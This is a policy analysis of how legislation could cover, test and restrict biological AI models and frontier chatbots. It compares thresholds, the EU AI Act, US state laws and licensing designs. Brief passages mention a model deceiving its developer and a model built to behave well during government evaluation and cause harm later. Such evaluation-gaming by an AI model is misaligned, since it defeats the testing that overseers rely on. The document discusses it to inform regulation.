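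Order 14110 set a lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data but gave no percentage, so a company that trained a model on 60 percent text and 40 percent DNA could have argued that the higher 10^26 threshold applied. The word "sequence" also left out protein structures, images and laboratory measurements, which biological models learn from too. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* uses a broader definition that covers all of these and requires only "substantial quantities" of biological data. That would close both gaps, though a statute would need to say how much is substantial. A fixed number of biological tokens would be harder to evade than a percentage, because adding text to the training data would not reduce it.

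### The developer's size and the model's purpose

A revenue threshold appeals to legislators because it spares small firms. It suits general-purpose models fairly well, since only rich companies can afford to train the most capable ones, but it suits biological AI models badly. Moulange and colleagues describe a field of academic and start-up laboratories around the world, many with almost no revenue.

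A revenue threshold is also hard to apply when several organisations develop a model together. Evo 2 came from researchers at the nonprofit Arc Institute, Stanford, Berkeley, the chip company Nvidia and several other organisations. If the law counts only the Arc Institute as the developer, the model probably falls below the threshold. If it counts Nvidia, the model is covered, because Nvidia's revenue is many times the threshold. Revenue is a reasonable basis for setting fees or deciding how much paperwork to require, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

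Selecting models by intended use has a different weakness, because these models are dual-use and other people can use them for purposes the developer did not intend. Before training, a regulator can read grant applications and licences, but these describe only the uses the developer hopes for.

The EU exempts models used only for scientific research. In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) considers this exemption narrow and says that the large version of ESM3 does not qualify because it has commercial uses. But a university group that trains a similar model for research and then publishes the weights has a better claim to the exemption than a company that sells access and checks its customers. If a bill needs a research exemption, the exemption could end when the developer shares the model outside the institution, so that the law covers releases but not internal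 experiments.

### Why the EU may have left biological models out

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties, including risk assessment and mitigation, on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Biological AI models may not count as general-purpose, in which case these duties would not apply to them, however dangerous they are.

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The AI model ESM3 can complete a partial protein sequence, predict a protein's structure or design a protein for a requested function. These tasks are distinct but all belong to protein science, and the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough.

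Qureshi and colleagues found that the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, can be read either way on whether ESM3 counts as general. Recital 98 says that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict hidden parts of the training data. Even the smallest ESM3 fits that description. Recital 99, however, gives text, audio, images and video as its examples, which suggests that legislators were thinking of models like ChatGPT.

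The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appear to leave biological models out. Under their working test, a model must have taken more than 10^23 operations to train, and it must be able to generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft proposed 10^22 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 model exceed the compute threshold but appear not to meet the language requirement. The Commission explains that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of capabilities. Its examples of models outside the law include those trained to play chess or to model weather or physical systems.

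The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the test may have exceptions in both directions. It also says the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission still bases its enforcement on them.

Hopkins sees two ways to bring biological models under the Act without amending it. The Commission could declare that protein and DNA sequences are a form of language, or it could use paragraph 20 of the guidelines, which covers models that fail the working test but are exceptionally general. The language argument is weaker because the guidelines refer to text and speech, and their reasoning is about communicating with people, which protein and DNA sequences aren't used for. Recital 98 supports using paragraph 20, but the Commission would have to decide that a model can be general while working only in biology.

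Even then, neither Evo 2 nor ESM3 reaches 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would have to designate them individually as systemic risks. The Act seems to allow for this, since the designation criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. But designation also requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it is unclear how to compare a protein model with a chatbot in those terms. Qureshi and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that the Act did not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

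An American bill can avoid the problem by defining biological AI models separately, so that coverage does not depend on whether a specialist tool is "general". The Commission's FAQ describes a way for developers to contest the law's extra duties that is worth copying. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law is meant to address. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

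### Lists of capabilities of concern

A law could also name the dangerous capabilities and cover any model that has them. Pannu and colleagues have published the most detailed list of these capabilities for biological AI models. They started with the outcomes that federal policy already considered grounds for reviewing laboratory research, and matched each one with AI capabilities that might help cause it.

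Nine entries on the list cover research of concern in general, including making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which hosts it can infect, and making it resistant to treatment. Another four cover pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and Pannu and colleagues would test for those first. When they wrote, only one of their examples, the design of virus variants that can escape immunity, had been fully achieved and scientifically confirmed.

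They considered listing pathogens instead but rejected the idea. Such a list is easy to follow, but it would have the same gap as the select agent list. A list of capabilities applies even to a model that never refers to a named pathogen.

The drawback of this list is that its categories are vague. One entry covers using pathogen genomes to model how an epidemic will spread, which public-health agencies do to plan their response. Another covers designing toxic molecules, and drug developers need to predict toxicity to avoid it. Pannu and colleagues accept that their categories are generic and that someone must turn them into standard tests with fixed thresholds. Until then, a statute that copied the list would leave many developers unsure whether it applied to them.

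In its 2024 response to the government, the Johns Hopkins center proposed something easier to apply. It said that a biological AI model should get closer scrutiny if it meets any of three criteria:

- its developer claims that it has a capability of concern;
- its training data includes highly sensitive biological data;
- its training took more than 10^23 operations.

The center narrowed the capabilities to those that could lead to a pandemic, either by making it much easier to bring back a dangerous virus that is extinct or exists only in laboratories or by helping to create a new one. It also wanted the government to drop the word "novel" from its definition of these models, because a developer could otherwise argue that a design was too close to existing sequences to count as novel.

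Pannu proposed that Congress give CAISI the authority to define the narrow set of biological AI models that pose risks to society, and the money and staff to keep the definition current. She told the subcommittee that there was no comprehensive shared understanding of which capabilities matter, which is a good reason not to fix the details in a statute.

If Congress leaves the definition to CAISI, the agency might take years to act, or a later administration might tell it to define the set as empty. Order 14110 dealt with delay by setting temporary thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department chose its own. Congress could similarly enact a short default list, such as the four pandemic entries, that applies until CAISI replaces it.

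The published list, the three criteria and the proposal to Congress all come largely from people at the same Johns Hopkins center, so their agreement is not independent support. But a different group, Moulange and colleagues, reached a similar view in 2023. They called for precise definitions of a "biological design tool of concern" and suggested modeling them on the federal categories for risky research.

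### If capability is known only after training

One objection to using a list of capabilities to decide which models a law covers is that developers cannot test a model before they train it. They can calculate in advance how many operations the training will use, but may not know what the finished model can do.

The objection applies mainly to duties that must begin before the model is finished, such as protecting the weights from theft during training or leaving certain data out, because the law then has to rely on a forecast. Many other duties, such as testing before release or meeting conditions on release, can apply to the finished model.

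The capabilities of biological AI models are somewhat easier to forecast than those of chatbots, because developers usually build biological models for a specific purpose. For example, a team that wants to predict which virus variants will escape a vaccine has to collect data on immune escape and choose a way to measure success. The Johns Hopkins center points out that the same measure can also serve as a test for danger. A regulator could therefore learn a lot from the project plan alone. The center uses the term "review-based" assessment for judging a model from its documents without testing its outputs.

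A regulator could also forecast a large model's abilities by asking for tests on a smaller version while the large one is still in training. The Evo 2 team, for example, trained models with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The small model's results would not carry over completely. The larger Evo 2 was more sensitive than the smaller one to deletions in two types of RNA gene, so some abilities grow with scale. The regulator could use the forecast to decide which duties apply during training, then confirm or correct it by testing the finished model.

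### A cheap filter followed by an assessment

A law can combine the bases for coverage in two stages, since none works well alone. In the first stage, the developer would fill in a short form that requires no experiments. A biological AI model would go on to the second stage if it met any of the three Johns Hopkins criteria, with "claims" widened to include capabilities that the developer is aiming for. A general-purpose model would go on if it exceeded a higher compute threshold or if its developer had already rated it at a level such as OpenAI's "High" or Anthropic's CB-1. In the second stage, reviewers would read the model's documentation and, if that left doubt, have the model tested for the listed capabilities. The full set of duties would apply only to models that showed at least one of those capabilities.

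An example with invented numbers shows how errors build up. Suppose there are 1,000 biological AI models and 20 of them have a capability of concern. The filter selects 90 percent of these dangerous models and, wrongly, 10 percent of the rest. Of the selected models, the assessment then flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and, wrongly, 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Models assessed | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
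|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess every model | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 49 |
| Filter, then assess | 116 | 16 | 4 | 5 |

The filter cuts the number of assessments by almost nine-tenths, and far fewer harmless models end up under restrictions, but the law misses about twice as many dangerous models. Whether the reduction justifies the extra misses depends on how much harm one missed model could do. If legislators think one could cause a pandemic, they should make the filter broad, since a false alarm at that stage leads to a review and not a ban.

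Evo 2 would probably be such a false alarm. The filter would flag it because its training compute is far over 10^23 operations, but its developers left the most worrying viruses out of the training data and have published evidence that it handles human viral proteins poorly. A reviewer could clear it fairly quickly on that evidence, perhaps on condition that the developers report any later version trained on different data.

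The filter is most likely to miss small, specialised models. A tool the size of RoseTTAFold, trained on data that nobody has yet classed as sensitive, would not be caught if its developer said nothing about dangerous uses. The criterion on claims may even discourage developers from testing their models, because a developer who runs no tests has nothing to report. It would help if developers had to state on the form what a competent developer should know about the model, so that they could not plead ignorance. It would also help if CAISI could call in any model for assessment after a warning from outside scientists, much as the European Commission can designate a model after an alert from its scientific panel.

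Combinations of models are harder to deal with. Hopkins notes that biological tools work well in series, with the output of one becoming the input of the next. Two tools that each pass an assessment could together have a capability on the list, and their developers may never have heard of each other. An assessor can test a new model alongside the tools that people commonly use with it, but not with tools that nobody has released yet.

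## Requiring tests and disclosure before release

Once a law covers a model, someone has to test the model's capabilities before its release. No US federal statute requires such testing. California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish a safety plan and a summary of their test results, but let the developers choose the tests. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, but this requirement probably does not cover biological AI models.

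### How a testing duty works

A company that has trained a new chatbot could carry out a testing duty in seven steps:

1. It writes a threat model, which is a description of who might misuse the chatbot and how. One example is a biology graduate working alone who wants to make a known virus.
2. It picks tests that fit the threat model. For the lone graduate, these could be questions about failed experiments, or a trial comparing people who have the chatbot with people who don't.
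3. It tests a version without safeguards, to measure the model's underlying ability.
4. It compares the results with a threshold that the company or a regulator set beforehand.
5. If the model is over the threshold, the company adds protections, such as filters on answers or identity checks on users.
6. It tests the protected version by having people try to get dangerous help from it.
7. It reports the results, and repeats the tests after any major change to the model.

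The company needs to test the model both with and without safeguards to find out why it appears safe. The model may contain little information about viruses, or it may contain a great deal that its safeguards keep it from revealing. In the second case, it is no longer safe if someone steals the weights or bypasses the filters. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the decision to release one should depend on how it performs without them.

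*AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 *Science* article by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, calls on officials to set thresholds in advance and make it clear when a model has crossed one. Otherwise a company that gets a bad result could be tempted to redefine what counts as bad.

Even a clear threshold can be hard to apply if the test is short. Suppose the threshold is 40 percent on a test of 50 questions, and a model gets 18 right, or 36 percent. The standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 50), or about 6.8 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 23 to 49 percent. The model's true score could easily be over the threshold. The developer would need about 390 questions to be 95 percent confident that a model scoring 36 percent has a true score below 40 percent. A regulator could require the top of the interval to be below the threshold, which would give developers a reason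 to run longer tests.

*Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models* (Hopkins, 2025) advises legislators to put thresholds like these in regulations rather than statutes, since agencies can update regulations fairly quickly. This is usually good advice, but the Agriculture Department took almost five years to revise its list of dangerous agents, so a bill should also give the agency a deadline for reviewing its thresholds.

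### Who should do the testing

A model's developer can usually test it fastest. Its engineers have the version without safeguards, know how to get good results from it, and can start before training ends. But the developer loses money if a bad result delays a release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that American AI companies assess their own compliance with their safety policies, and that nothing happens to a company that weakens its commitments. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without publishing a safety report.

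An outside auditor has less at stake in any single release than the developer does. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. An agency could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all covered developers. The law would also need to guarantee auditors access to more than the public version of a chatbot, since they can't use that version to measure what the model does without safeguards.

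An embedded evaluator works inside the company, much as some bank examiners work inside large banks. The FRONTIER Act, the pending House bill, includes this idea. An evaluator who is present during testing can notice that engineers ran a test five times and reported only the best result, which an auditor reading the final report might miss. Evaluators who spend years in one company may start to share its views, so it would make sense to move them between companies.

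Government testers can use classified information about what attackers are trying to do. They can also run the same tests on every company's models, so the results are comparable. Their main difficulty is staffing, because the companies they test want to hire the same people. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest letting the testing agency hire quickly and set salaries individually. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, adds that the agency should look for people who know both AI and biology.

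She also warns CAISI against testing for everything. AI companies already run large and costly sets of biosecurity tests, and she doubts that a government body could maintain dozens of its own. She wants CAISI to start with the outcomes that matter most, above all pandemics, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then design tests. This suggests dividing the work, with developers running the full set of tests and government testers repeating the few relevant to pandemics. That division is compatible with a proposal from Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, who want biological evaluations that outsiders can reproduce and a federal body can audit.

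### Why biological AI models need different tests

A tester can often check a chatbot's answer about a virus against a textbook, but may have nothing to check a biological AI model's output against, because the model may have produced a sequence that has never existed. Hopkins told an audience in 2025 that this makes three problems worse.

Testing a model can itself create dangerous information. Testers who ask a biological AI model for a harmful design might get a new one, which they would then have to keep secret. The risk is smaller with chatbots, because testers are mostly looking for facts already known to science.

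Testing could also lead to a laboratory accident. It is hard to confirm that a model's biological design works without making it, and making a dangerous one could cause the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

The third problem is that the danger may appear only when someone uses several biological tools in series. One test can show that a chatbot gives a harmful answer, but Hopkins expects that a biological AI model may need several evaluations alongside other tools.

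Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using proxy tests, which measure a harmless ability that resembles the dangerous one. To find out whether an AI-run laboratory could make a dangerous virus, for example, testers could see whether it can make a harmless one without human help. The threshold might be a certain percentage of steps that the AI has fully automated.

Proxies must closely resemble the real danger to be useful. A proxy test using only bacterial viruses would have made Evo 2 look more dangerous than it was, because the model handles human viruses poorly. Testers can reduce this problem by also comparing a model's predictions with published laboratory results, as Evo 2's developers did. This comparison creates no new organism, but it provides little evidence about designs that go beyond existing data.

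A further difficulty is that users can retrain an open model. The developers of the original Evo left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, as Evo 2's developers later did. Within weeks of the original Evo's release, other scientists had retrained the published weights on data about viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a benign family, but Bloomfield and colleagues cite the case as a reason for oversight to account for later retraining. Before release, testers could retrain a copy in a secure facility and measure how much it improves. The retrained copy would be more dangerous than the original, so they would need to delete or guard it.

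### The 2024 proposal for mandatory evaluation

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to give a federal agency authority over a narrow class of advanced biological AI models. The agency would send each model for an independent safety and security evaluation before release and could impose protective measures if the results warranted them. It would design the tests with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and update them often.

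The proposal would cover models trained with very large amounts of both compute and biological data, as well as models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. The tests would check for abilities that could contribute to a major epidemic. Officials would then decide whether to limit access, starting from a presumption that the model should be open.

The duty would apply regardless of who paid for the research. Bloomfield and colleagues compare it with the Food and Drug Administration's rules for human trials, which private drug companies must also follow to get a medicine approved. They argue that scientists already accept formal review of research on people, animals and dangerous pathogens, so reviewing a few AI models would not be a new kind of burden.

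An American law of this kind would reach much of the field. According to 2024 figures from Bloomfield and colleagues, 58 percent of 59 publications on biological AI models had an author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models that used the most training compute. A developer abroad could still publish a model that Americans download. Bloomfield and colleagues want countries to align their rules, but do not want the leading countries to weaken their tests to do so.

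The article also says that the biological models of the time would probably not pose a substantial risk by its own measures. It argues for acting anyway because scientists could already produce good data on what makes pathogens dangerous and would soon produce more. That is a reasonable argument for building a testing system early, but a weaker one for strict limits on models that have not yet shown a dangerous ability.

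Hopkins would do more of the evaluation before development, when a reviewer can judge the project plan without creating anything hazardous. She suggests that a developer who has done a risk assessment at that stage may not need another evaluation before release.

This exchange makes sense for a small model with a single purpose. It is riskier for a large model, because some abilities appear only as models grow, and riskier still if the developer plans to publish the weights. For most models, a regulator could accept the early assessment and ask for a short check before release that the developer used the data and methods it described. Only models that changed, or that did unexpectedly well in the developer's own measurements, would need full testing.

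### What the enacted laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. Developers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and in most cases to use independent outside testers. Meta declined to sign, but it must still meet the Act's requirements and can choose another way to show that it does.

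The EU may add some oversight of biological AI models that fall outside the Act. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, a draft Biotech Act that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would create an advisory group to monitor biological AI models and alert EU institutions to any that might pose "biological systemic risk". The group would need test results to do this well.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and uses outside testers, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using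 its models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, as first enacted in December 2025, required developers to keep detailed test results and put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that brought the law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The State Senate's bill for the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals and replaces the earlier article. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the amended law, so New York may be able to add detail without another statute.

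Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The release reports and audits start in January 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). The New York penalties in the table come from a summary by BillTrack50 (2026), which tracks legislation, and the Illinois deadlines for reporting incidents come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

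| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Developers with the main duties | Those whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
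| Biological risk | The Code lists biological risks for assessment | "Expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duty | Test the model, reduce risks, report to the AI Office | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a summary of risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Deadline for the report on a new model | Before it goes on the market, under the Code | At or before release | At or before release | Before release |
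| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
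| Must anyone approve the release? | No | No | No | No |

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons as a risk but is not legally binding.

### Gaps in the state laws

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical except for Illinois's audit requirement, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed their approach as the basis for a national standard. If it became one, the gaps in these laws would affect the whole country.

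The most basic gap is that developers set their own thresholds. A company could comply by promising very little and doing only that. Breaking a precise promise can bring a penalty, so company lawyers have a reason to recommend vaguer wording. A company can also change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A federal bill could avoid this gap by having an agency set minimum tests and thresholds, while leaving developers free to do more.

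Another weakness is that California and New York allow a developer to publish its report at the moment of release. Outsiders can still read the report and press for changes if the model runs on the company's own servers, but people may have downloaded thousands of copies of an open-weight model before anyone has finished reading the report.

A dangerous test result also does not count as a "critical safety incident" in California or New York. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophe, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A company that discovers its unreleased model could help make a weapon does not have to report the finding as an incident, although the result should appear in a later summary. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a federal reporting rule that includes demonstrated dangerous capabilities, which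 would give the government earlier warning.

The definition of catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly also used, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. California and New York exclude information that people can already find in a substantially similar form without an AI model. This brings the idea of uplift into the law, but leaves unclear whether the exclusion applies when a model combines public facts from fifty scientific papers into a new explanation suited to a particular user's equipment. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think this ability to combine scattered knowledge matters more than whether a model can be tricked into revealing something dangerous. A bill could state that the exclusion does not cover such explanations.

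The state laws also do very little about biological AI models. The laws in California and New York cover only models that are trained on a broad dataset and designed for general output, which would probably exclude a model like Evo 2 even if it passed the compute threshold.

Finally, the states have limited means of checking what companies report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement in California will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit should help. According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary of the law, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must come out within 30 days. But the developer hires the auditor, who checks whether the company followed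 its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. And because the audit is yearly, a model might be in use for many months before an auditor looks at how the company tested it.

### Voluntary testing

CAISI already tests models for companies that agree to it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that this process is voluntary and limited to cybersecurity, so it does not cover biological risks. The White House accord of September 2026 includes outside safety audits, but it is also voluntary.

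Voluntary testing lets CAISI try a new test without first writing a regulation, and companies may be more open with testers who cannot fine them. It also lets the government gain experience before Congress decides what to require. But a company can refuse when its model most needs testing, for example when early results look bad and a rival is about to release a similar model.

Biologists have made a voluntary pledge, Responsible AI x Biodesign, to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and to use them before releasing a model. Bloomfield and colleagues welcome the pledge but do not think it is enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack biosecurity expertise, and there is no standard way to assess the risks.

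One middle course would not need a new statute. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend making federal contracts, grants and computing credits conditional on basic biosecurity requirements, which could include testing. Every company and university that wants such support would then have a strong reason to cooperate.

### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result does not prove that the model lacks it. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Specialists use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability.

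The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a test's result. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. Someone who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one correct answer, if the attempts are independent. That person also has to recognise which answer is correct. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial often could not, but an expert would have a much better chance.

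Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 show how this can affect a safety decision. In one exercise, two-person teams of general biologists used the model to design laboratory protocols, and expert graders rated their work as comparable to or better than that of specialist teams. On one task, about 16 hours of work with the model produced what graders estimated could otherwise take 40 to 95 working days. But the model also invented citations, lost track of constraints in long sessions and recovered poorly from errors. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledged that several of these limitations "can likely be alleviated through better harnessing and prompting", meaning better software around the model and better instructions. Such failures may therefore be poor evidence of safety, because a skilled user could soon find ways around them.

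A law can reduce this risk by requiring testers to try as hard as a capable attacker would, and to record their tools, time and number of attempts. The EU's Code of Practice already asks signatories to do something similar. Testers should also repeat tests when better tools become available, because those tools can make an unchanged model more capable. California, however, requires developers to publish a new report only when they release a new or substantially modified model.

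Hopkins raises the more extreme possibility that a hostile state could build a model to behave well during a government evaluation and cause harm later. Asking the model more questions of the same kind would not reveal this. Testers would have to examine where the model came from and how its developer trained it, which is difficult if the developer is abroad and does not cooperate.

### Sensitive results and developers who cannot test

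An attacker might learn from a full test report which model to use and what to ask it. California and New York therefore let companies redact their reports to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets. Companies must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. But California's statute does not require companies to send the state the original, so officials may know no more than the public.

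Requiring two reports would be better. Government testers with security clearance would get the questions, the answers and the full results. The public report would give the number of testers, their qualifications, how long they worked, whether they tested the model without safeguards and whether it crossed the threshold. These details would not help anyone make a weapon, and they would let outsiders judge the quality of the testing. When MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, it could say only that the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts.

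A large AI company can hire virologists and build a secure testing facility, but a university group that has trained a biological AI model may have neither the money nor the expertise. If the law simply orders the group to test its model, it may do the job badly or give up on releasing the model. The Evo 2 team got its safety evaluation from Pannu of the Johns Hopkins center, but a small laboratory may not know whom to ask.

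Hopkins wants CAISI to work out which biological AI models most need testing and offer their developers help. She thought in 2025 that the number would be very small, so free testing should be affordable. Delay might be a bigger problem for the scientists than expense, because another group could publish first while they wait. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the testing body to have enough money to work quickly.

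## Giving government the power to delay or block a release

Even when a test shows that a model is dangerous, officials need separate legal authority to block its release. In California, New York and Illinois, developers do not need official approval to release a model, whatever the tests found. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. This power, like the Act's duties, probably does not cover biological AI models.

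Legislators have four main designs to choose from. The table lists them from the most demanding for developers to the least.

| | Licence | Waiting period with government access | Agency stop order | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the burden of proof | The developer | Nobody | The agency | The agency |
| What they must show | That the model is safe enough | Nothing | That the model poses a danger defined in the statute | The same, to a judge |
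| Time limit | None, unless the statute sets one | A fixed number of days | The order expires unless the agency renews it | The judge or the statute sets it |
| Appeal | The developer can challenge a refusal | Little to appeal, since nobody makes a decision | A hearing at the agency, then a court | Either side can go to a higher court |
| If the agency does nothing | The model stays unreleased | The release goes ahead when the days run out | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead |

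### How the designs differ in practice

Much of the evidence about biology is inconclusive, so the burden of proof alone would decide many cases. Suppose a company has trained a chatbot that outscores most virologists on written questions, and nobody has run a laboratory trial with it. If the law requires a licence, the company must persuade the agency that the chatbot is safe enough. High scores mean that the usual tests can no longer rule out danger, so the company will struggle to do this and the chatbot will stay off the market. If the law provides only for stop orders, the agency must show that the chatbot is dangerous. The one sizeable laboratory trial found that older models made little measurable difference, so the agency will struggle too, and the chatbot will reach the public.

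The choice between licences and stop orders also determines who suffers when an agency is slow. A licensing office as slow as the Agriculture Department's review of dangerous agents would keep useful models from scientists for years, while an equally slow office with only stop orders would leave dangerous models available. Requiring a licence is easier to justify for a few models than for a whole field. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 biological AI models, requiring a licence for every model would hold up 980 harmless ones, compared with five if only the models flagged by the two-stage assessment needed a licence.

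A waiting period delays every covered model by the same amount but cannot block any of them. Officials can use the time to run their own tests and warn the developer about what they find. A three-week waiting period would be too short for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which took eight weeks in the laboratory. It would be long enough for written questions and planning exercises if the testers had prepared them in advance. A waiting period is most useful when combined with a stop order, because officials then have time to find a problem and the authority to act on it.

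A stop order doesn't affect most developers and lets an agency act within days. The agency depends on test reports, outside evaluators and whistleblowers to learn of the danger. It also issues the order on its own judgment, so a company may lose weeks of sales before a court reviews the decision. If the agency needs a court order instead, the company can keep operating until a judge agrees with the agency. That protects companies from officials who act on weak evidence or for political reasons. But the judge may know little about virology, and an open-weight developer could publish its model while the lawyers are still preparing the case.

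### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

In 2023, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A framework published that year by Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent body, and would have tied their licences to testing, risk management and incident reporting. CSIS says the politics have changed dramatically since then.

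*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses several existing US government approval systems as models for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug from early laboratory research through human trials to a final review, and monitors for harm after approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it, similar to a rule requiring one permission to train an AI model and another to release it.

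Drug law is also a useful guide to what should happen when an agency doesn't respond. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the FDA objects. To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's approval, however long that takes. An AI law could similarly let a developer offer a model to a small group of verified scientists if the agency doesn't object by a deadline, but require explicit approval to publish the model's weights, because publication is irreversible.

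The comparisons have limits. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, and doctors can count side effects among patients who take a drug as directed. A model's biological danger depends on what a malicious user would do with it, and testers have no record of past attacks with AI to check their methods against. Regulators can also ground aircraft, withdraw a drug or shut down a reactor after a mistake, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

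Approval can also give false confidence. The FAA let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency with few AI specialists would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way.

Mark and Scher favour an approval system but doubt that ordinary rulemaking can keep up with AI. They conclude that Congress would have to create the system, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power under an old statute. They advise Congress to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that a company that is refused permission knows what it can challenge.

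Governments have often waited for a disaster before acting, as when the United States created the FAA in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Waiting is more dangerous with contagious diseases than with aircraft, because an outbreak can keep growing after the first accident.

### Bills that require testing or access

No current federal proposal would create a full licence. The nearest is a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar anyone from deploying an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer takes part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. Publishing a system's weights would count as deployment. The developer would have to give the department the code, training data and weights on request.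 Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill does not set a standard that a model must meet before release. The department would send each developer a formal report on the risks it found and develop recommendations for containing them, but a company that had cooperated could still release a model that did badly. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and does not state whether a company taking part must wait for the results. A fixed testing period would prevent a company from claiming the right to release its model on the first day of testing, and the department from trying to hold a model for a year.

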